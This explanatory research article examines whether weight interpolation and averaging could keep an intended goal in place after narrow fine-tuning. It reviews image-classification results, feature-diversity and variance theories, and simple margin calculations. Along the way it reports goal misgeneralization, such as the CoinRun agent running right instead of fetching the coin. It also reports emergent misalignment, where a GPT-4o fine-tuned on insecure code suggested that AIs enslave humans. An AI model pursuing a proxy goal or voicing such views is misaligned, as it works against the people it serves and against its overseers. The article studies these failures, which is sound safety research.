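# Do weight-averaging robustness theories predict that intended goals survive narrow fine-tuning?

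## What is weight averaging, and why might it protect a goal?

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks of the same design have weights that match up one for one, so averaging takes the mean of each matching set and uses the results as the weights of a new network of the same size. Running the new network takes no more compute than running one of the original networks. An output ensemble takes more compute because it runs every model on the same input and averages their predictions.

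Most uses of weight averaging start from fine-tuning. Developers seldom train a large model from scratch for each task. Instead, they fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. Here "original model" means the model before that further training, and "narrow fine-tuning" means further training on data from one small domain or task. Fine-tuning usually works on the task itself, but fine-tuned models often cope less well than their original models with distribution shift, where later data differs from the training data. An example is giving a pencil sketch to a classifier that was fine-tuned on photographs.

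Weight interpolation is averaging with two models, the original and the fine-tuned one, and an adjustable share for each:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and α, a number from 0 to 1, is the fine-tuned model's share of the mixture. The formula gives the original model at α = 0, the fine-tuned model at α = 1, and their plain average at α = 0.5. If Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, then the fine-tuned weights are the original weights plus Δ, and the formula reduces to the original weights plus αΔ. Interpolation therefore multiplies every weight change by α, which shrinks the changes but keeps their relative sizes the same.

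That second form is convenient when developers fine-tune with an adapter (LoRA), a small low-rank weight update trained on top of a frozen model, because they only need to scale the update. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies this to a simulated robot, varying α from 0 to 1 without retraining to trade a learned style of movement against the robot's earlier capabilities.

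### The result from image classification

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) established this use of interpolation under the name WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". The experiments mainly used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without any examples of the task. Given a caption for each class name, such as "a photo of a lemon", it picks the one that best fits the image.

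They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then tested it on ImageNet and on five datasets that show the same kinds of object in different pictures. One of the five recreates the ImageNet test set with newly gathered images. The others contain artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP had the following accuracies, in per cent.

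| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered it on the shifted datasets by more than four. The half-and-half mixture recovered that loss and gained nearly five points more, and it also scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. If averaging two models only averaged their accuracies, the mixture would have scored about 56% on the shifted datasets. It scored 63.0%, and a theory of weight averaging has to explain the seven-point difference.

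The results behind this average varied by dataset. On the hard photographs, fine-tuning cut accuracy from 49.8% to 36.7%, while the mixture scored 52.2%. On the reproduced test set, which most resembles ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 61.9% to 70.9%, and the mixture raised it slightly further. The half-and-half mixture doesn't always beat the original model. With BASIC-L, a stronger image model, it scored 83.4% on the shifted datasets, compared with 84.1% for the original, and the mixture beat the original only with a better-chosen α.

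The method still performs about as well as newer, more elaborate techniques. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared them on four of the shifted datasets, where the method averaged 64.4% and the best newer technique 64.6%. Researchers also use it to limit forgetting. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an image model fine-tuned on one set of birds had lost ability on another. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised one of its scores on the held-out birds from 71.6 to 82.3, while the matching score on the birds it had trained on stayed at about 91. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a language model, mixing 0.4 base model with 0.6 Wolof-adapted model, a ratio chosen after a sweep over α.

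All of this concerns skills and knowledge. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only image classification, though they expected their findings to apply more broadly. Whether the findings apply to goals is a separate question that requires some definitions first.

### Goals, proxies and misalignment

The intended goal is what the trainers want a model to pursue in all situations. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns equally good scores because it coincides with the intended one during training. Those scores alone can't distinguish the two goals, so a model may learn either.

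In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had worked as well as getting the coin throughout training, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

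The scores need careful reading because an agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a later run of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

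This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a proxy goal in situations where that goal differs from the intended one. Competence distinguishes it from a loss of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and incurred repeated penalties. Their definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little prompting or further training would produce the intended behaviour. They also include InstructGPT, a language model that its trainers meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless,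 but which behaved as if the aim were to be informative even when the information was harmful.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training lacked levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Training never finds the exact optimum, but stops within some margin of the best score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than that margin (with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1), then some policy that counts as good enough in training pursues the proxy in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it will. In practice, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Averaging would therefore be most useful to trainers who cannot supply such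 examples, perhaps because they have not thought of the situations in which the goals diverge.

Much of the evidence on language models comes from studies of a second kind of failure, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves broadly on unrelated prompts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) return to an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes told users that AIs should enslave humans, or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with a tiresome husband. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with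 0% for the original GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave like this. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching.

Emergent misalignment is different from goal misgeneralization. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". The insecure-code model behaves badly in many different ways, whereas the CoinRun agent consistently heads for a particular place. The change in GPT-4o is better described as a change in disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests. If averaging undoes emergent misalignment, that is evidence about dispositions, and extending it to goals requires a further argument.

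### The analogy and what it needs

The proposal that averaging might protect a goal applies the image result to language models. The original model is now a language model that already has the intended goal, and narrow fine-tuning teaches it both a new skill and a proxy. The proxy corresponds to a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere, like the grass behind most photographs of cows. Deployment corresponds to the shifted data. If the analogy holds, mixing some of the original model back in should restore the intended goal in deployment while keeping the skill, much as mixing CLIP back in restored accuracy on sketches.

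The literature on goals offers some support for this. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralized goal can resemble a classifier that relies on unreliable features, since both work well on the training distribution and fail outside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, which is much the same problem in supervised learning, except that the shortcut is in the reward function a policy seems to optimize.

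The analogy requires the original model to already have the intended goal. Wortsman and colleagues faced a milder version of this requirement, since they could interpolate with the pretrained model only because CLIP could already do the task without fine-tuning. It is less clear how good the original has to be. A weak original is a bad sign, but averaging can still help. On iWildCam, which tests how well models recognise animals in pictures from unfamiliar camera traps, Morelli and colleagues give ViT-B/16 a score of 11.0 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 35.6 after, while an equal mixture of the two models got only 30.8. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also reports no benefit from interpolation on this dataset. But for Wortsman and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP by default, interpolation raised the score from 39.9 to 46.1,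 even though the original model scored just 15.5.

This requirement is harder to meet for goals. The CoinRun agent doesn't meet it. No earlier version of that agent pursued coins wherever they lay, so averaging it with its untrained starting point would not restore that goal. A fair test would first train an agent on randomly placed coins, then fine-tune it on levels with the coin at the end, and then interpolate between the two sets of weights. With language models, researchers tend to assume the requirement is met. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use the original model as a safe reference during fine-tuning and say they "presume" it to be aligned.

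The fine-tuned model must also have learned the new skill, or there would be no reason to prefer a mixture to the original. And some value of α must keep both the skill and the goal. This last condition is the most likely to fail, and the image experiments don't guarantee it, because Wortsman and colleagues observed good mixtures for their models and datasets but did not prove that such mixtures must exist. The proxy and the skill could fade together as α falls, so that every mixture that has the skill also pursues the proxy.

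Three accounts of why averaging works are relevant to whether it would protect a goal. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that the two models rely on different spurious features, and that combining them reduces the influence of each feature. A second account, from Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, is that averaging several fine-tuned models cancels errors that vary from one training run to the next. The third mainly describes a limit, which is that averaging works only when the models' weights are close enough together.

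The analogy is imperfect because a classifier can be checked against the correct label for each ImageNet image, whereas a goal has to be inferred from many actions, and the same actions often fit several goals. Langosco and colleagues note that their agent's behaviour in CoinRun might have reflected a tendency to run towards tall, left-facing walls, and they needed extra experiments to favour "move right". Shah and colleagues allow for this ambiguity in their definition, under which a model "has" a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well, regardless of what the network represents internally.

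It is therefore hard to say what the average of two goals would be. When two classifiers disagree about a photograph, their average still gives a label that is either right or wrong. An agent halfway between "get the coin" and "go right" might fetch the coin whenever it lies close to the path, fetch it in some levels but not others, or hesitate between the two. An average score would not distinguish these behaviors, and only some of them would count as keeping the intended goal.

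## Can averaging dilute a proxy goal as it dilutes a spurious feature?

Lin and colleagues found many test images that the original CLIP and the fine-tuned CLIP both got wrong but the mixture got right. A mixture that only chose between the two models' answers could not have corrected these errors. The researchers attribute the corrections to the two models' different spurious features. If proxy goals behave like spurious features, averaging might dilute them too.

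### How two wrong answers can average to a right one

A toy example with three animals illustrates the idea. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning it predicts the right answer in any setting, while background and fur are spurious. One model has learned shape and background, and another has learned shape and fur. Both classify every training photograph correctly. They are then tested on a photograph of a brown dog on grass.

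| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-and-background model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape-and-fur model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but in different ways. Both give "dog" a score of 0.4, so their average does too, while only one model scores each wrong answer highly, so averaging halves that answer's score. This depends on the errors being different. If the dog had dotted fur instead, both models would score "cow" at 0.6, and so would their average.

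There is some evidence that this happens in real models. Lin and colleagues found that the reverse case, where both models are right and the mixture is wrong, made up only about 0.5% of images in each dataset. The mixture corrected two wrong answers much more often, especially on the shifted datasets. On the artistic renditions, these corrections accounted for more than the whole improvement, because the mixture did slightly worse than its better parent on images where the parents disagreed. Heat maps of the image regions behind some predictions also suggest that the two models used different features and the mixture used more of them, though a few heat maps are weak evidence about a whole model.

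### What the theory predicts

In the formal version of the theory, each feature a model has learned adds one point to the score of one of three classes, and the model predicts the class with the most points. Invariant features always add their point to the right class. Spurious features do so throughout training, but under distribution shift each one breaks with probability p, and a broken feature adds its point to one of the three classes at random. At p = 0.9, a spurious feature therefore adds its point to the right class 40% of the time and to each wrong class 30% of the time.

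In the worked case, each model has learned two invariant features and three spurious ones, and the models share no features. A single model fails outright when all three spurious features favour the same wrong class, which then wins by three points to two. If two favour one wrong class and the third favours the other, the right class ties with the class that has two. Averaging the two models pools four invariant and six spurious features. A wrong class then wins only if all six spurious features favour it, or if five do and the sixth favours the other wrong class.

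Proposition 1 gives the resulting accuracies:

$$A_{\text{single}} = 1-\frac{p^3}{9}, \qquad A_{\text{ensemble}} = 1-\frac{2p^5}{81}-\frac{17p^6}{729}$$

At p = 0.9 these come to 91.9% for each model and 97.3% for the ensemble. The single-model figure appears to be a mistake. If a tie counts as half an error, as it does in the ensemble formula, a single model's error rate is 5p³/27 and its accuracy is 86.5%. The paper's simulation results are close to this, at 86.6% for each model and 97.4% for the ensemble. Pooling therefore helps more than the proposition implies, cutting the error rate from 13.5% to 2.7%.

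Averaging helps because spurious features break independently, so five of six will seldom break in the same direction. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, which excludes errors that vary between training runs.

Averaging helps less when the two models have learned some of the same features. If they share one invariant feature and one spurious one, the accuracy of the weight average falls to 94.8% in theory and 94.3% in simulation. Shared features also have more influence in a weight average than in an output ensemble. A model in this theory has one set of weights that selects features and another that turns them into class scores. Adding two models doubles a shared feature's weight in both sets, so it counts four times as much as an unshared feature, compared with twice as much in an output ensemble.

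This extra influence is useful if the shared features are mostly invariant. Lin and colleagues conjecture that they are, because there are few invariant features to learn and many spurious ones. They acknowledge that they have no proof, but the conjecture would explain why weight averaging beat output ensembles on the shifted versions of ImageNet. If it is wrong, averaging can sharply reduce accuracy. By the same calculation, averaging two models that shared all three spurious features but neither invariant one would give an accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 86.5% for each model alone.

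An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much the variety of spurious features matters. Lin and colleagues put 32 coloured patches in each image. In training, each patch's colour revealed the digit, with a different colour code for each patch. In testing, each code could fail independently. In a second dataset, all 32 patches had the same colour, so there was only one spurious feature. They trained small networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, at p = 0.8.

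| Networks in the ensemble | 32 separate colour codes | One colour repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

With 32 codes, each network relied on a different subset of patches, and adding networks helped. With one code, every network learned the same cue, and sixteen networks did no better than a single network. The experiment combined the networks' outputs rather than their weights, because weight averaging needs models that started from the same pretrained network, and no suitable one existed for these images. It therefore supports the argument about diversity but doesn't test weight averaging.

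### Over-confidence

Averaging also works best when the two models produce scores of similar size. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies both of the model's sets of weights by λ, which multiplies its scores by λ². The model still prefers the same class, but with more confidence. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 58%, and with λ = √5 that rises to 99%.

Proposition 4 uses that value because, in the worked case, the original model's lead for the right class is at most five points, one for each of its features. The fine-tuned model's smallest lead for a wrong class is one point, which counts for more than five once λ exceeds √5. The fine-tuned model then determines the mixture's prediction whenever it scores one class above all others, and the original can only break ties. According to the proposition, this lowers the mixture's accuracy by more than 34p³/729, or 3.4 percentage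 points at p = 0.9.

Fine-tuned CLIP is over-confident. On the hard photographs its average confidence was over 70%, but its accuracy was 37%. Lin and colleagues tried two training techniques that discourage over-confidence. Label smoothing replaces a fully certain training label with a slightly less certain one, and Mixup trains the model on blends of two images and their labels. Using both raised the mixture's average on the shifted datasets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Some of that gain may come from having a better fine-tuned model. But giving the ordinary fine-tuned model a smaller share throughout the network, chosen separately for each dataset, also raised the average, to 64.1%. Reducing its share in the last layer alone did not raise it.

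Language models can become over-confident too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose at least fivefold in every model. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%.

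Mixing the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights restored some of the calibration. In the larger Gemma models, the best mixtures had α around 0.4 to 0.5. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter mixtures were more accurate than both models they combined, beating the instruction-tuned ones by more than four points. This resembles the image result, and feature diversity might explain it, but Hu and colleagues did not examine which features the models used and say they have no formal theory of why mixtures beat both original models. They also found that toxicity rose as the pretrained share grew. Here the safety training was in the fine-tuned model, so mixing in the pretrained weights diluted it.

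### From features to goals

When the theory is applied to goals, actions take the place of classes, whatever in the model favours the intended goal takes the place of the invariant features, and each proxy takes the place of a spurious feature. For example, narrow fine-tuning might give a customer-service model several proxies: offering refunds, closing tickets quickly and apologising at length. When a customer reports a safety hazard, the intended action is to alert a person. If each proxy favours a different wrong action, no wrong action gets a high score, and the intended action can win even with a modest one. Averaging models that have different proxies should make this more likely.

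Averaging would not, however, dilute a single strong proxy that both agents share, such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right. This case resembles the digit experiment with one repeated colour, because the same cue drives the agent's behaviour in level after level.

When an agent competently pursues a proxy, its actions work towards one outcome, so its errors tend to point in the same direction. This is a serious problem for the analogy with spurious features, because the feature-diversity theory relies on errors that point in different directions. The theory may therefore apply better to a loose collection of bad habits than to a coherent proxy goal.

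Interpolation has an advantage here because the original model may lack the proxy altogether. If it does, the theory's large collection of features is unnecessary, and the outcome depends only on whether the original model's preference for the intended action outweighs the fine-tuned model's preference for the proxy action.

Take a situation in which the two goals call for different actions. Let b be the margin by which the original model scores the intended action above the proxy action, and let s be the margin by which the fine-tuned model scores the proxy action above the intended one. If scores mix in the same proportions as weights, the intended action's lead in the mixture is

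$$(1-\alpha)b-\alpha s$$

Setting this to zero gives the point at which behaviour flips:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{b}{b+s}$$

The mixture favors the intended action when α is below α* and the proxy action when α is above it. If b = 1 and s = 3, α* is 0.25, so an equal mixture favors the proxy action. If b = 3 and s = 1, α* is 0.75, and an equal mixture favors the intended action. So averaging does not generally guarantee that the intended goal survives, even when the original model has that goal and the arithmetic is as simple as possible.

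If the original model already leans towards the proxy, b is negative and no mixture prefers the intended action. For example, a chat model might have learned to please its users during earlier training, and fine-tuning on customer-satisfaction scores might have strengthened that tendency. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones would weaken the tendency without removing it.

The model must keep its new skill as well, and the same arithmetic shows when it can. Suppose that on the narrow task the original model prefers an unskilled answer by a margin m, while the fine-tuned model prefers the skilled answer by a margin g. The mixture gives the skilled answer when α is greater than m/(m+g). A mixture with both the skill and the intended goal exists only if

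$$\frac{m}{m+g}<\frac{b}{b+s}$$

which simplifies to m/g < b/s. With m = 1, g = 3, b = 3 and s = 1, any α between 0.25 and 0.75 works. If instead b = 1 and s = 3, the mixture acquires the skill at exactly the point where it loses the goal, and no α works.

If fine-tuning makes the model over-confident by exaggerating its preferences for the skilled answer and the proxy action by the same factor, g and s grow together. The range of suitable values of α then moves closer to zero but doesn't disappear. An equal mixture might fail where a smaller share of the fine-tuned model would succeed, which fits the improvement Lin and colleagues got by reducing that share in CLIP.

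It also suggests how trainers can choose α when they have no examples where the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior. They can't measure b or s, but they can measure skill on the narrow task. Choosing the smallest α that keeps this skill gives the intended goal the best chance of surviving, though they still wouldn't know whether that chance was high enough.

One simplification in the calculation is that scores mix linearly, which is true of an output ensemble but only approximately true of a weight average. Lin and colleagues examine the difference for a small two-layer network close to its pretrained weights. The two methods agree on effects that come from changing either layer alone, but differ on effects that need changes in both. Weight interpolation multiplies each layer's change by α, so an effect that needs both is multiplied by α². At α = 0.5, it falls to a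 quarter of its original size instead of half. A proxy that depended on such joint changes would fade faster than the formula predicts, but so would a skill that depended on them.

The margins also vary between situations, so no single α* describes a model. An equal mixture could behave well in nearly all tests, where b = 3 and s = 1, and pursue the proxy in the few cases where b = 1 and s = 3. Language models also usually sample their output instead of always choosing the highest-scoring option. With only two options and standard sampling, an equal mixture would choose the proxy action about 73% of the time when b = 1 and s = 3, and still about 27% of the time when b = 3 and s = 1. The flip is therefore a gradual change in how often the model chooses the proxy action. Even if that frequency is modest, a long task gives the model many opportunities to choose the proxy action, and doing so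 once can change every situation that follows.

### The theory applied to language models

Yong Lin, first author on the feature-diversity paper, also co-led an attempt to extend that work to language models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that score well with a reward model built from people's preferences. This training can make a language model worse at other things, a loss called the alignment tax. They tested whether interpolating between the models from before and after RLHF could recover the lost abilities without giving up the reward.

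Its theory considers two models that have learned two tasks, each using n features, of which n_o are common to both models. If the tasks have the same set of possible answers, averaging can help on both, because each model contributes features that are useful for the other's task. The accuracy of one model depends on the quantity (1−p)√n, and averaging multiplies that quantity by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}$$

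The factor is about 1.41 when the models have no features in common, about 1.15 when they share half, and 1 when they use the same features, in which case averaging doesn't help. Averaging also doesn't help when the tasks have no answers in common, but it does no harm.

That last case would be encouraging if a skill and a goal were separate tasks, because a mixture could then keep both, according to the theory. But an intended goal and its proxy apply to the same situation and the same set of possible actions, and they differ on which action is right. The proposition doesn't cover that conflict because it assumes both models have learned to give correct answers.

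In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues trained the language model OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions and then applied RLHF using data on helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily worsened, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. They compared interpolation with other remedies, including stopping training early, penalising weight changes, training only small adapters and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. All of these reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward somewhat, and interpolation gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them.

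Replaying old training data was the closest competitor to interpolation. The team mixed in up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, which beat interpolation on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Interpolation needs no replayed data, whereas the replayed sample, they suggest, was too small a fraction of the pretraining data to cover every ability.

To test the theory further, the researchers divided the model's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They averaged one part at a time with the model from before RLHF and left the rest as it was after RLHF. Averaging the input part improved both the reward and the other abilities, and this also held for two other RLHF algorithms. They attribute this to early layers handling basic features, such as word representations, that are useful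 for many tasks. The result fits the theory, but the experiment didn't measure which features the layers contained, so other explanations remain possible.

They then let the mixing proportion differ between the three parts, which improved the trade-off further. Dividing the model into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than three, probably because the proportions began to overfit the reward. Interpolation also gave a good trade-off for Zephyr-7B-β, a model built on Mistral-7B.

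The study is unclear about its best mixing proportion. Its formulas define α as the share of the model after RLHF, and it reports that α = 0.2 reduces forgetting with no loss of alignment performance. Taken literally, this means that a mixture that is four-fifths pre-RLHF model keeps all the benefit of RLHF. A mixture at 0.2 even had a higher win rate than Zephyr in a test of helpfulness (9.32% compared with 8.10%). These results would be easier to understand if 0.2 were the share of the pre-RLHF model. Because the paper is unclear on this point, it isn't a reliable guide to how much of an original model is enough.

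More importantly, the study measured abilities and reward, not goals. A high reward could come from pursuing the intended goal or any proxy that the reward model scores highly. Alignment was also the new training in this study, and averaging was meant to preserve reading, common sense and translation, whereas the proposal would use averaging to preserve a goal.

### When different models don't mix well

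There is evidence that models can differ too much for averaging to help, although the feature-diversity account suggests that they should differ. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged all 2,415 possible pairs of 70 CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the better of their two members on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets. Only some improved on both, and these tended to come from pairs whose fine-tuning had changed the weights in similar directions.

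The measure of similarity was the cosine between the two models' weight changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The merging method, Model Stock, uses that cosine to decide how much of the average change to keep in each layer:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}$$

At a cosine of 0.5, the layer keeps two-thirds of the average change, and at a cosine of 0 it returns to its pretrained weights. The detailed comparison of layers covered only one successful pair and one unsuccessful pair, but a follow-up test gives broader support. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built a larger average by adding only models whose changes were similar enough to those already in it. This average did about as well as one built by checking accuracy at each step.

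This finding is less of a contradiction than it seems, because two models can change their weights in similar directions and still make different mistakes, and the study didn't measure which features they used. Model Stock also discards more of the fine-tuning when the models' weight changes are less aligned, so some of the poor results may come from that rule rather than from averaging itself. The finding doesn't apply directly to interpolation between a fine-tuned model and its original, because every pair in the study consisted of two fine-tuned image classifiers, and the original has no weight change to compare. It does suggest that diversity isn't enough, and that the differences between averaged models must be compatible as well as useful.

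The same paper proposes MonoSoup, a possible improvement on plain interpolation that needs only one fine-tuned model and the original model. In each layer, MonoSoup separates the weight change into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then scales the two groups by different amounts. On ImageNet, removing the weak directions lowered accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, even when the remaining directions contained 95% of the change's squared size. Rescaling them instead improved average accuracy on the shifted datasets by about one percentage point over the strongest baseline. MonoSoup also improved Qwen3 language models' results in mathematics and question answering.

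Plain interpolation scales all the weight changes by a single factor. A method that scaled directions separately could shrink the proxy's directions more than the skill's, which could create a workable mixture where interpolation offers none. This would require the proxy and the skill to lie in at least partly different directions. MonoSoup scales directions separately, but it sets its factors from the structure of the weight changes alone, without information about which changes produce a proxy, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it only on accuracy.

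## Would averaging several training runs cancel a proxy goal?

The second account of weight averaging is about errors that vary from one training run to the next, which the feature-diversity theory leaves out. In fine-tuning, a random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs on the same data with different seeds give somewhat different models. If a proxy goal arose by chance in one run, averaging that run with others should weaken it.

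Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues developed this account for image classifiers in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). Their method, DiWA, fine-tunes one pretrained network many times with different seeds and moderately different settings, then averages the resulting weights.

### What averaging removes from the error

The theory measures error as the squared gap between a model's prediction and the right answer. Because any particular run is partly luck, it then averages over all the runs that could have happened. For a weight average of M models, the expected error is

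$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}+O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

with each term averaged over the test inputs.

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the mean prediction of all possible runs, so it reflects the mistakes that runs tend to share. Variance is the expected squared distance between one run's prediction and that mean. Covariance measures how much two runs' predictions differ from the mean in the same direction. The last term, locality, is the error added by averaging weights instead of predictions. It grows with the square of the distance between the models' weights, and the formula is useful only when this term is small.

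If the runs are independent, the covariance is zero and averaging ten models cuts the variance to a tenth. If all the runs make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all. The bias is the same in both cases, however many models are averaged.

The method improved accuracy on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections in which each test uses a style or setting that was absent from training. Mean accuracy was 65.6% for a single fine-tuned network, 67.6% for an average of 20 runs' weights, and 68.0% for an average of 60. On one of the collections, Ramé and colleagues also compared models from separate runs with snapshots taken along a single run. The separate runs made more varied errors, and their average outperformed the snapshots' average as the number of models grew.

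### Unfamiliar inputs and broken cues

Variance should be large when the test inputs look unlike the training inputs. Training constrains a network's predictions less on inputs far from the examples it has seen, so separate runs differ more on those inputs. Ramé and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks, under simplifying assumptions about the training data. They call this difference between training and test inputs diversity shift, and it is the main kind of shift in the DomainBed datasets.

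Bias should be large when the link between a cue and the right answer changes, which the paper calls correlation shift. Every run has learned the old link, so they all make the same mistake. The paper's example is ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Colour mostly agrees with the correct label in the training data, but in the hardest test it agrees only about one time in ten. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score about 10% on that test.

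A single network scored 10.3% on that test. Averaging the weights of 20 runs gave 10.6%, and averaging the weights of 60 gave 10.3%. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks gave 9.9%, so the failure isn't caused by the weights being too far apart.

When the researchers used data from the test setting to pick the best single network, its accuracy rose to 21.5%, while the uniform average of 20 networks stayed at 10.6%. Some runs evidently relied on colour less than others, and averaging them with the rest lost that advantage. Fishr, a training method designed to find cues that hold across settings, reached 58.9% when selected the same way.

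### Which kind of error is a proxy goal?

"Go right" seems to play the same role in CoinRun as colour. It matched the intended goal on every training level, but stopped matching when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. If so, goal misgeneralization is mostly bias, which averaging runs would not remove.

CoinRun doesn't match ColoredMNIST exactly, though. The most likely label for a given ColoredMNIST image differs between training and testing. The right move on a given CoinRun screen is always the same, but the test screens, with the coin in the middle of a level, had never appeared in training. Ramé and colleagues call it support mismatch when inputs fall outside the range of the training data, and they count it as bias too. But training doesn't determine what a network does on such inputs, so runs can also disagree about them, and that disagreement is variance. How much of a proxy goal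 is bias therefore depends on how many runs learn the same proxy.

Competent pursuit of the proxy is some evidence that bias is the larger part of the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their trained agents on levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior. They scored the agents by the proxy, which they had never used as a reward. Proxy scores were high where intended-goal scores were low, which suggests that agents doing badly on the intended goal could still pursue the proxy. If unfamiliar screens had merely confused the agents, they would probably have done badly on both. But one competent agent can't show whether a run with a different seed would learn the same goal.

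In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. The researchers then offered each agent a choice between two new objects in 1,000 test mazes. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, going for a yellow gem instead of a line is goal misgeneralization.

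When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem and reached it efficiently, while a few had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The researchers attribute much of this to images being stored as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one, and the choice is arbitrary. When they retrained the agents on plain black backgrounds and offered a red line against a green one, the preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents had no strong preference.

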